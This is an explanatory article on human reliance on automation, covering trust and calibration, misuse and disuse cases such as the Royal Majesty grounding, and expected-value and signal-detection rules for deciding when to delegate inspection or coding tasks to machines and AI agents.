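# Appropriate reliance on automation: when delegating a task is the rational choice

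## What does it mean to rely on a machine, and when does reliance go wrong?

Appropriate reliance on automation is a topic in human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. It concerns the choice between doing a task yourself and handing it to a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Researchers first studied this choice with autopilots, alarms and factory controllers, and people face the same choice with current AI systems.

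An inspector in a pipe factory must pass or reject each weld based on an X-ray image. She can study the image herself, which takes several minutes, or let an image-reading program decide. Both she and the program miss some cracks and reject some sound welds. The inspector is the *operator*, the person who is responsible for the task and decides whether to hand it over. The program is the *machine*, which here means any automated system that could do the task or advise on it. *Delegation* means letting the machine's answer or action replace the operator's own.

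The inspector could set up the work in three ways, and relying on the program means something different in each. Under full delegation, the program's verdict is final and she never opens the image, so she relies on it by handing over the task. If the program serves as an adviser, it displays a verdict she may reject, and she relies on it by adopting that verdict. Her reliance is clearest when her own reading would have been different. Under supervision, the program sorts the pipes by itself while she watches the line, ready to step in, and she relies on it mostly by not intervening. That makes her reliance hard to observe, because an operator who has checked and found nothing wrong behaves much like one who has not looked.

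### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" and "rely on" mean nearly the same thing. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See that later researchers often cite for its definition of trust, distinguishes them. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation about what another party will do, a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, or the state of vulnerability itself. To organise these definitions, Lee and See used a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances permit. For them, trust is a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so it belongs to the last stage of this framework.

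Reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An inspector with a backlog may let a program check welds even though she thinks it is mediocre, while one who is very confident in her own skill may leave an program she considers excellent switched off. So a researcher cannot infer trust from reliance alone, and a designer who increases trust may not increase reliance.

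A machine's trustworthiness is how capable it is at the task in question. Operators rarely see this directly. Lee and See group the information operators do have into three kinds: performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The inspector may know the program's past record, understand roughly which patterns in an image it responds to, or know that its makers intended it for steel and not for aluminium.

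Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches the machine's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. They also define *resolution*, which is how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An inspector has poor resolution if she trusts a program that catches half the cracks about as much as one that catches nearly all of them. Their third property, *specificity*, is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The inspector's trust has functional specificity if she trusts the program on straight seams but not on elbows, and temporal specificity if she stops trusting it on the day the X-ray tube begins to fail.

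Calibration is a useful idea, but it is less precise than it looks. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on which trust equals capability, but an attitude and a detection rate have no common unit, so "equals" means little until somebody chooses a scale. A general inclination to trust is also a poor predictor of whether reliance will go wrong. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest one possible explanation, that trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what the machine can do, but leave the question for further study.

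### Misuse and disuse

The usual terms for reliance that goes wrong come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. *Disuse* is under-reliance, in which the operator neglects or underuses the machine. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with the remaining tasks. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

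A standard case of misuse is the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* on 10 June 1995, about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people on board. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the cruise line, describes what happened. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed. The autopilot wasn't programmed to handle that change, and the ship no longer corrected for wind, current or sea. When it ran aground, it was about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

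The officers were supervising a machine that acted, and they had several chances to notice its error. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar but did not confirm by eye which one it was because, he later said, the central console showed he didn't need to. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the master he had. He did nothing when lookouts then reported tower lights, a flashing red light, and blue and white water ahead. Widening the radar's range from 6 to 12 miles would have revealed Nantucket. A separate radio navigation system, which he knew to be accurate in those waters, would have given him a second position.

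"Misuse" fits better than "bad luck" because the officers kept relying on the machine after evidence suggested it was wrong, when a check would have taken almost no effort. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked temporal specificity because it did not change when the machine's capability fell sharply within the first hour. Others were also at fault. The NTSB listed poor training and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system alongside the officers' "overreliance" in its probable cause. The ship's owner had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered, which comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse.

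A warning whistle muffled with tape on a freight locomotive is an example of disuse. On 4 January 1987, at Chase, Maryland, three coupled Conrail freight locomotives ran past a stop signal and onto the track of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at 120 to 125 miles per hour. Sixteen people died in the collision. The freight cab had a whistle that sounded when the engineer failed to acknowledge a change to a more restrictive signal, but it could not apply the brakes. According to the NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988), investigators found the whistle wrapped so tightly in duct tape that they could not hear it over the idling engine of a neighbouring locomotive. When they slit the tape, it sounded at its normal 95 to 105 decibels. Federal inspectors reportedly found six to eight more taped whistles on other Conrail locomotives.

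Some engineers told the Associated Press that crews sometimes muffled the warning whistle because it annoyed them (*Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says*, 1987). The engineer in the accident denied taping the whistle, so whoever taped it for some quiet may not have been on the train when it crashed. A muted whistle also preceded a 1979 collision on the Union Pacific line. A brakeman had muted it with a rag, and a relief crew later ran into another train, and two crew members died.

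Chase is a clear example of disuse, but how much harm the disuse caused is less clear. The NTSB listed the muted whistle only as a contributing factor. It identified the probable cause as the engineer's impairment from marijuana and the failure of the railways and their regulator to put automatic backup devices on every train. An impaired engineer might not have braked in time even if the whistle had been audible.

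### The standard, and the tools it needs

"Over-reliance" and "under-reliance" both presuppose a right amount of reliance. Human factors researchers commonly define it by an economic rule, under which a rational decision maker relies on the machine when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Misuse is relying on the machine when the rule favours not relying on it, and disuse is the reverse. The outcome alone does not show whether either occurred, because sensible and foolish choices can both turn out well or badly. Decision makers have to apply the rule before they know the outcome, which requires a little probability theory.

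A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is. For repeated events such as weld inspections, one can think of it as the share of cases in which the event happens over the long run. A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to the operator, with losses counted as negative. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. If a mistake costs $100 and happens one time in twenty, its expected cost is $5 per case, even though each case costs either $100 or nothing.

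When a program inspects welds for cracks, flagging a cracked weld is a *hit*, passing one is a *miss*, and flagging a sound weld is a *false alarm*. A machine's reliability in a detection task like this should be described by both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, because a single percentage may not show which kind of error it makes.

Suppose now that 1% of welds are cracked, and that the program flags 90% of cracked welds and 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 welds, 100 are cracked and it flags 90 of them. Of the 9,900 sound welds it flags 495. That makes 585 flags, and only 90 of them, about 15%, mark a real crack. The calculation is an instance of *Bayes' rule*, which gives the probability of a condition once a piece of evidence has come in:

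$$P(\text{crack} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15$$

The left-hand side means "the probability of a crack, given a flag". The 1% in the calculation is the *base rate*, the share of all welds that are cracked. The base rate strongly affects the result. If half the welds in a batch were cracked, about 95% of the program's flags would be correct, even with the same error rates.

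Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are often common because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions did not consider how rare the condition is. Acting on an alarm can be rational even when it is probably false, though an inspector who meets more than five false alarms for every real one will be tempted to stop looking at them. If a missed crack costs $10,000 and a needless rejection costs $100, ignoring a flag has an expected cost of about $1,540 and rejecting the weld has an expected cost of about $85, so she should reject the weld.

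### Why "rely on reliable machines" is not enough

Whether to rely on a machine depends on more than how reliable it is, as the weld example shows. Here are three ways of handling the same 10,000 welds, with the costs just given and an inspector who catches 95% of cracks and wrongly rejects 1% of sound welds.

| Who decides | Verdicts correct | Cracks missed | Sound welds rejected | Cost of errors |
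|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every weld passes | 99.00% | 100 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| The program | 94.95% | 10 | 495 | $149,500 |
| The inspector | 98.96% | 5 | 99 | $59,900 |

Passing every weld without inspection gives the highest share of correct verdicts, but its errors cost by far the most. The inspector does better than the program. A trainee who misses 20 of the 100 cracks and rejects as many sound welds as the program does would make errors costing $249,500, more than the program's. The trainee should therefore leave the task to the program, even though the program has not changed.

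People seem to find this comparison hard with both unreliable and reliable machines. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites evidence that operators may keep depending on diagnostic automation after its reliability has dropped below about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it. The point at which a machine stops being useful depends on how well people manage without it, so 0.75 should not be treated as a general cut-off. When a machine is good, people can make the opposite error and use it too little. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) had 127 people perform a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their aided performance with that of an optimal strategy. Aided performance fell short throughout, and the gaps were widest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest,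 which is when the aid should have helped most.

Because the stakes differ, a program can also be worth using in one factory and worse than no inspection in another, even with identical error rates. If the same welds were used in garden irrigation pipe, a missed crack would cost $200 instead of $10,000. Passing every weld without inspection would then cost $20,000, while the program's errors would cost $51,500, nearly all of it from discarding sound pipe.

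The table leaves out the effort of doing the task oneself. With the original costs, the inspector's errors cost $89,600 less than the program's over 10,000 welds, or about $9 a weld. She should therefore keep the task if reading an image takes $5 of her time, but give it to the program if it takes $12, even though she knows she is the better judge of welds.

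## When does expected value favour handing over the task?

The pipe inspector faces a decision problem, which decision theorists describe in four parts. The *acts* are her options: reading the image herself or letting the program decide. The *states* are the facts she doesn't know when she chooses, such as whether the weld is cracked and whether the program will judge it correctly. Once she assigns *probabilities* to the states and *payoffs* to each combination of act and state, she can choose the act with the highest expected value.

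### Comparing two sets of error rates

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied this method to detecting failures. Their criterion requires the miss and false-alarm probabilities of both the human and the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones.

The derivation is short. Let $P$ be the prior probability of a failure. Let $C_m$ be how much worse a miss is than a hit, and $C_f$ how much worse a false alarm is than correctly leaving a sound item alone. Whoever decides, with miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, has an expected cost of errors per case of

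$$P\,m\,C_m + (1-P)\,f\,C_f$$

The machine is the better choice when this sum is lower for the machine than for the human. With subscripts $H$ for human and $M$ for machine, that condition becomes

$$P\,C_m\,(m_H - m_M) > (1-P)\,C_f\,(f_M - f_H)$$

The left side is what the machine saves by missing less, and the right side is what it adds in false alarms.

Suppose a factory checks 1,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty. The inspector misses 20 faulty parts and wrongly flags 90 sound ones, while the machine misses 10 and wrongly flags 180. Handing the job to the machine prevents 10 misses and adds 90 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss costs more than nine times as much as a false alarm, even though the inspector classifies 89% of the parts correctly and the machine only 81%. If scrapping a sound part costs $10 and letting a faulty one leave the factory costs $50, the inspector's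 errors cost $1,900 and the machine's $2,300. If letting a faulty part leave costs $200 instead, the inspector's errors cost $4,900 and the machine's $3,800.

The factory could also do without either of them, by passing every part or scrapping every part. Which of the four policies is cheapest depends on how many false alarms a miss is worth:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest policy |
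|---|---|
| Below about 1.1 | Pass every part |
| 1.1 to 9 | Inspector decides |
| 9 to 72 | Machine decides |
| Above 72 | Scrap every part |

The last row follows from giving misses enough weight, although it looks odd. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) includes the extreme case where false alarms do no harm and have no limit, so one could catch every error by rejecting everything.

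If the machine has lower rates of both errors, it beats the inspector whatever the costs are. If faulty parts are very rare, the machine's extra false alarms far outnumber the misses it prevents. With the same error rates but only 10 faulty parts in 1,000, the machine would prevent one miss and add 99 false alarms, so a miss would have to cost more than 99 false alarms to justify using it. A factory that improves its production line may therefore have to give the job back to the inspector, even though neither she nor the machine has changed. If half the parts were faulty, the break-even would be one false alarm, and comparing accuracy would be enough to decide only if the two errors cost the same.

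Engineers have often divided work by simpler rules. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes *comparison allocation*, which gives each function to the human or the machine, whichever is more capable, often using Paul Fitts's 1951 list of their strengths. That rule gives no clear answer in the parts factory, because the inspector is better at clearing sound parts and the machine is better at catching faulty ones. Under *leftover allocation*, designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. *Economic allocation* keeps a function with a person when automating it would cost more than hiring someone to do it. Inagaki objects that the leftover and economic rules ignore the people involved, who may end up with unsatisfying jobs and no clear idea of their responsibilities. An expected-value calculation has the same fault unless its payoffs include these effects on people.

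The machine's error rates may also be adjustable. Many detectors produce a score, and somebody chooses the score at which the machine raises a flag. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies C. K. Chow's 1957 result that the threshold that minimises losses depends on the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a miss, so the same detector should flag more readily as misses become more harmful relative to false alarms. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety alarms commonly set thresholds very low to avoid misses, and most of the alarms are then false. An operator who thinks a machine flags too often should ask whether its threshold was set for her losses or someone else's.

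The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated a policy of stopping a robot and resetting it at every alarm. This avoids the rest of a doomed attempt when the alarm is correct, but a false alarm discards an attempt that would have succeeded. In one test setting, even with perfect detection of failures, the policy stopped being worthwhile once it interrupted more than about 10% of successful attempts. A real alarm rule interrupted 9.68% of them and still raised the cost per completed task, because it missed some failures and caught others late.

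At the other extreme, one option's expected cost can be so much lower that the operator's own opinion doesn't change the best choice. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives the example of a control room where an alert signals that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Going to look when the container is empty costs 750 shekels, and cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. Cleaning therefore has the lower expected cost once the chance that the container is empty exceeds about 87%. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees with it, that chance is 99.997%, so going to look has an expected cost of about 750 shekels, against 0.14 for cleaning. Cleaning is still the better choice when the operator suspects that the alert is false, because the alert is much more reliable than the operator's suspicion.

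### Adding effort: the delegation threshold

So far the calculation has left out the work itself. Suppose the machine succeeds with probability $p$ and the operator with probability $q$. Delegating takes effort $c$, which includes any fee, and doing the task takes effort $e$. Success brings a gain $r$, and failure does a harm $h$. The two expected values are

$$\text{delegate: } pr - (1-p)h - c \qquad\qquad \text{do it yourself: } qr - (1-q)h - e$$

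Delegating has the higher value when

$$p > q - \frac{e-c}{r+h}$$

The right-hand side is the *delegation threshold*, the lowest chance of success at which handing over the task is worthwhile. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) use a special case in which the user always succeeds alone ($q=1$) and loses only the gain if the task fails ($h=0$). The threshold then becomes their rule, $1-(e-c)/r$. Their example is a software engineer who can write a requested feature herself or give it to an AI coding agent.

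Say the feature is worth 100 to the engineer, writing it takes effort worth 40, and delegating it costs 10. If a failure does no further harm, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 0.70. If a failure would also do damage worth 900, for instance by corrupting customers' records, the threshold rises to 0.97.

Delegating saves her 30 in both cases, but the saving buys less when the stakes are high. The difference between success and failure is worth $r+h$. When that is 100, each percentage point of success is worth 1, so saving 30 makes up for a success rate 30 points lower. When it is 1,000, each point is worth 10, and the same saving makes up for only 3 points. As the stakes grow, effort matters less and less, and the threshold approaches the operator's own success rate:

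| Operator's success rate | Threshold with no further harm | Threshold with harm of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

Under the formula, high stakes favour keeping a task with a human only when the human is better at it. If an engineer succeeds 90% of the time and an agent 95%, the agent is the better choice at any stakes, and its advantage grows with the harm a failure would do. This assumes that their failures are equally harmful. If the agent's mistakes are stranger or harder to repair than the engineer's, the formula needs a separate, larger value of $h$ for the agent.

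The table also assumes that someone must do the task. If the engineer can drop the feature without losing anything, delegating must also have a higher expected value than doing nothing, which requires $p$ to exceed $(h+c)/(r+h)$. With harm of 900, this threshold is 0.91. An engineer who succeeds 60% of the time should therefore drop the feature rather than build it herself or delegate it to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

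### Delegating to AI agents

When an AI agent works through a task of many steps, a single figure for harm or effort can leave out a lot. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, including reversibility, verifiability and duration. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiments, but these characteristics affect the threshold fairly directly.

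Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects of the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast deleting a database with flagging an entry in it, and sending an email with drafting one. In the formula, reversibility mostly changes $h$. If the engineer could repair the corrupted records for 50, her threshold would fall from 0.97 to 0.80. She can sometimes lower the threshold in this way by changing what she delegates, for example by having the agent draft an email that she sends herself.

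Verifiability is how easily someone can tell whether the task succeeded. Suppose the engineer can see immediately and effortlessly when the agent has failed, and that failures do no damage. She can then write the feature herself, spending the effort of 40 but still getting the gain of 100. Delegating therefore has the value $r - c - (1-p)e$, and it beats doing the task from the start when $p > c/e$. With her numbers the threshold is 0.25, so an agent that fails seven times in ten would be worth trying first. If each failure does irreversible harm of 900, the threshold returns to about 0.97, because redoing the work doesn't remove the harm. Checking also usually takes effort, which must be subtracted from the saving.

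Duration matters partly because redoing a task takes time. If the agent works for two weeks and the engineer discovers on the last day that it has failed, she may be unable to start again, in which case her threshold goes back from 0.25 to 0.70. Conditions may also change during a long task. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the delegator to keep revising her estimates of success, time and cost during the work, and to move the task elsewhere if another option would be better even after counting what the switch would waste.

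They also discuss overhead, the cost of negotiating, specifying and verifying the work. For a short, predictable and unimportant task, overhead can exceed the task's value, so they suggest skipping the elaborate protocol. In the formula, $c$ is then greater than $e$, which puts the threshold above the operator's own success rate, and no agent can meet it if she always succeeds. Overhead can also be decisive for critical tasks, because rigorous monitoring may make an AI agent more expensive than a person.

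One of their proposals is stricter than expected value justifies. They would delegate a task only when there is a precise way to verify the result, and would keep breaking the task into smaller pieces until each piece has one. That is sensible when failures do a lot of damage. But if a failure does no further harm and the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the engineer with a threshold of 0.70 gains by delegating even if she never finds out which tasks failed.

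Tomašev and colleagues treat the choice as a balance among several objectives, such as cost, speed, quality and privacy. They recommend an option that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no available alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. This removes clearly inferior options but often leaves several. In the parts factory it would leave both the inspector and the machine, since one has fewer false alarms and the other fewer misses. To choose between them, the manager would still need to know what a miss costs.

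### Why maximise expected value?

The usual argument for expected value is that, over many thousands of parts, the average cost of errors will almost certainly be close to the expected cost, provided that the errors are largely independent. The argument is weaker for an operator who faces a choice only once, such as a captain deciding whether to let the autopilot land in an unusual storm, because a single outcome can be far from the average.

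One reply is that people make many choices over a lifetime, and maximising expected value in all of them tends to work out well even if no single choice recurs. This reply fails when one loss is large enough to outweigh everything else. A stronger reply comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected *utility*, where utility is a measure of how much she values each outcome. Their proof does not depend on repetition, so it covers the single case. Utility can also differ from money, so losing $2 million can be more than twice as bad as losing $1 million.

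A person is *risk-averse* if she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected monetary value. Suppose the engineer owns 1,000 units and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook assumption. A failure that does 900 units of harm would nearly ruin her, so her threshold rises from 0.97 to about 0.99. She will accept about one failure in 90, whereas a risk-neutral engineer would accept one in 33. If she owned 100,000 units, the threshold would stay at 0.97 to two decimal places. A large company should therefore be close to risk-neutral about most of the tasks it delegates, though an employee who could lose her job over a failure may reasonably be more cautious.

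No degree of risk aversion can justify keeping a task that the machine does equally well for less effort. If the operator and the machine are equally likely to succeed ($p = q$) and their failures are equally harmful, delegating leaves the operator better off whether the task succeeds or fails, so anyone who prefers more to less will delegate. Risk aversion can therefore raise the threshold for delegating towards the operator's own success rate, but not beyond it.

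Not everyone accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give the worst outcomes extra weight, beyond how bad they are for that person. In a simple version of her theory, a chance of success $p$ counts as $p^2$. The engineer's threshold would then be about 0.985 when a failure does harm of 900, and about 0.84 when it does none. The limit in the previous paragraph still holds, because delegating remains better in both outcomes.

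Sheridan and Parasuraman also consider criteria other than expected value. A standard alternative in decision theory is *maximin*, which means choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It doesn't use probabilities, which is a serious weakness here. Under maximin, if the engineer is certain to succeed, she must not delegate to any agent that could fail. But if she has even one chance in a million of failing, her worst outcome from doing the work herself is to fail after spending 40, which is worse than failing after spending 10 on an agent. She must then delegate, even to a very bad agent.

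Another approach is to limit one kind of error and minimise the other, as the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* does by fixing the false-alarm rate. In the parts factory, a limit of 100 false alarms would rule out the machine, and a limit of 15 misses would rule out the inspector. Managers may like such limits because they don't have to put a price on a miss, but the limit still implies one. A manager who rules out the machine is acting as if a miss cost less than nine false alarms.

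Risk-averse operators also have reason to care whether failures happen at the same time. A thousand inspectors make mistakes on different days, but a flaw in a program used in every factory can affect them all at once. The expected number of errors may be the same, but the chance of a disaster is much greater. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on too few kinds of agent makes failures more correlated and could set off cascades.

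### When the probabilities are vague

An operator seldom knows the machine's success rate to two decimal places. Suppose the engineer can say only that it is between 0.90 and 0.99. If her threshold is 0.70, she can delegate, because the whole range is above it. If her threshold is 0.97, the rate could be above or below it. She could treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.945, and do the task herself. Or she could judge each act by its lowest expected value across the range, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal basis in 1989. She would then use 0.90 and reach the same decision. But if the harm is 275, the threshold is 0.92, and she would delegate if she used the average but not if she used the lowest value.

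The cautious rule doesn't by itself favour the human, because the engineer's own success rate may be just as uncertain as the agent's, say between 0.85 and 1. If she assumes the worst about the agent and the best about herself, she compares 0.90 with 1 and keeps the task when a failure would do harm of 900. She delegates if she assumes the worst about both, because she then compares 0.90 for the agent with 0.85 for herself.

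Some specialists have doubted that anyone can make these comparisons properly. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises a debate on the motion that allocating functions between humans and machines "can never be done on a rational basis". Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock against it. According to Inagaki, Sheridan, who chaired the debate, later wrote that using Fitts's list requires context-dependent data that are mostly unavailable. Sheridan's own criterion also needs error rates from the setting where people will use it.

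Break-even values reduce this problem, because the operator only needs to know whether the cost of a missed fault is above or below them. A factory manager may not know whether a faulty brake part will cost the company $50,000 or $5 million. If scrapping a sound part costs $10, a missed fault costs as much as at least 5,000 false alarms. That is far above nine, the point at which the machine becomes better than the inspector. It is also far above 72, so with these error rates the manager should trust neither of them to pass a part.

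## Should the choice be made once, or case by case?

Every policy in the parts factory so far has treated all 1,000 parts alike. Either one party decides on every part, or nobody checks any. That wastes information when the inspector and the machine make different mistakes, because a part that both flag is much more likely to be faulty than a part that only one flags.

How much information it wastes depends on how their errors are related. Suppose for now that the errors are *independent given the part's true state*. Among faulty parts, the inspector is then just as likely to miss one that the machine catches as one that it misses, and the same goes for false alarms among sound parts. She misses 20% of faulty parts and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, while the machine misses 10% and wrongly flags 20%. Multiplying these rates divides the parts into four groups:

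| Verdicts | Faulty parts | Sound parts | Odds that a part is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72 | 18 | 4 to 1 |
| Only the inspector flags | 8 | 72 | 1 to 9 |
| Only the machine flags | 18 | 162 | 1 to 9 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 648 | 1 to 324 |

The factory can now choose separately for each group. Suppose a miss costs as much as five false alarms. Passing the parts that only the machine flags means 18 misses, which cost as much as 90 false alarms, while rejecting them means 162 false alarms, so the factory should pass them. It should also pass the parts that only the inspector flags. The best rule is therefore to reject a part only when both flag it. This leaves 28 misses and 18 false alarms, which together cost as much as 158 false alarms, compared with 190 for the inspector alone and 230 for the machine alone.

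If a miss costs as much as twenty false alarms, it becomes cheaper to reject the parts on which the inspector and the machine disagree. Rejecting every part that either one flags leaves 2 misses and 252 false alarms, which together cost as much as 292 false alarms, compared with 490 for the inspector alone and 380 for the machine alone. At $10 for each sound part scrapped, the factory saves $320 per 1,000 parts in the first case and $880 in the second, compared with using the better of the two alone.

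### The machine's verdict as evidence

The table is an application of Bayes' rule, which is simplest to use in the form of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_M \times LR_H$$

$LR_M$ and $LR_H$ are the *likelihood ratios* of the machine's verdict and the inspector's. A likelihood ratio is how probable a verdict is for a faulty part, divided by how probable it is for a sound one. For the machine, a flag has a ratio of 0.90/0.20 = 4.5, and no flag has a ratio of 0.10/0.80 = 1/8. For the inspector, a flag has a ratio of 8 and a pass has a ratio of 2/9. The prior odds that a part is faulty are 1 to 9, so when both flag it the odds rise to 1/9 × 4.5 × 8 = 4.

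When the inspector and the machine disagree, their ratios multiply to exactly 1, so the odds of a defect stay at 1 to 9. This is a coincidence of these error rates, but it means neither verdict should override the other here. A disputed part should be rejected only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, the same point at which the machine overtook the inspector.

Using both verdicts also makes inspection worthwhile over a wider range of costs. Passing every part is now cheapest only when a miss costs less than 0.25 times as much as a false alarm, and scrapping every part is cheapest only when a miss costs more than 324 times as much. The limits were previously about 1.1 and 72.

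### When the errors overlap

Independence is a generous assumption. If a crack lies under a patch of grease, the inspector and the machine may both miss it, and a harmless scratch may look like a crack to both. Suppose their errors overlap as much as the rates allow, so that the inspector misses every faulty part the machine misses, and the machine wrongly flags every sound part she does. Then "reject when both flag" gives exactly the inspector's verdicts, "reject when either flags" gives exactly the machine's, and the whole gain disappears. With half that extra overlap, half the gain goes:

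| Overlap of errors | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 158 | 292 |
| Halfway | 174 | 336 |
| As much as possible | 190 | 380 |

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who watched for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm. The person and the alarm drew on independent, partly independent or dependent information, and the pair detected abnormal states less well as the dependence grew. The alarm did not always help more than it hurt, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought closer to real life. So a factory with a good inspector may gain more from a mediocre machine that measures something she can't see, such as an ultrasonic echo, than from a better one that examines the same surface she does.

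### Shifting the inspector's threshold

A yes-or-no verdict discards much of what the inspector knows, since some parts look slightly suspicious to her and others look plainly cracked. *Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists have used since the 1940s, represents how faulty each part looks to her as a point on a scale of evidence. Sound parts form one bell curve on the scale, and faulty parts form another further up that overlaps the first. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is the inspector's *sensitivity*, $d'$. She flags any part that falls above a threshold on the scale. Raising the threshold reduces her false alarms and increases her misses, but does not change her sensitivity.

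Sensitivity follows from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The inspector's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The machine's is 1.28 + 0.84, also 2.12. They are equally good at telling faulty parts from sound ones, and differ only in how readily they flag.

If the inspector sees the machine's verdict before she decides, she should use two thresholds, a lower one when the machine has flagged the part and a higher one when it hasn't. This is the *contingent criterion* model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, derive the thresholds from Bayes' rule. In the notation of the previous section, she should reject a part when the likelihood ratio of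 what she herself sees exceeds

$$\beta = \frac{C_f}{C_m} \times \frac{1-P}{P} \times \frac{1}{LR_M}$$

When a miss is as bad as five false alarms and she works alone, the last factor drops out and the threshold is 1/5 × 9 = 1.8. If the machine flags a part, the threshold falls to 0.4, so she should reject even some parts that look to her more sound than faulty. If the machine does not flag it, the threshold rises to 14.4, and she should reject only parts that look very clearly faulty. If her impressions follow the two bell curves, she will catch 93% of the faulty parts that the machine flags and wrongly reject 26% of the sound ones. Among the parts it does not flag, she will catch 42% of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 1% of the sound ones.

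The higher threshold is 36 times the lower one. As Meyer and Kuchar point out, this ratio depends only on how informative the machine is, so a trainee and a veteran should adjust by the same factor even though they differ in skill.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out several rules for combining a person with a machine, and some are much more efficient than others. Applied to the parts factory, with a miss costing five false alarms and errors independent, they give these costs:

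| Rule | Cost |
|---|---|
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | 210 |
| The better party decides everything | 190 |
| Reject only when both flag | 158 |
| The inspector shifts her threshold with the machine's verdict | 114 |
| The inspector and the machine pool their graded evidence | 88 |

Splitting disputes evenly is worse than leaving everything to the inspector. The last row assumes that the machine reports how strong its evidence is and that the inspector weighs that evidence perfectly against her own. Combining the evidence this way gives a sensitivity of $\sqrt{2.12^2 + 2.12^2}$, or about 3.0.

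Experiments with graded alarms have been less encouraging than the last row suggests. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe) found that student pilots did no better with a three-level alarm than with a two-level one. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) found that a graded alarm made performance worse when the machine was 90% reliable. People using it had a sensitivity of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the machine alone. Zhou tested only six people at each level of reliability, so the result is a weak guide to how large the harm is, but extra information clearly doesn't help an operator who can't weigh it.

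### When one choice is enough

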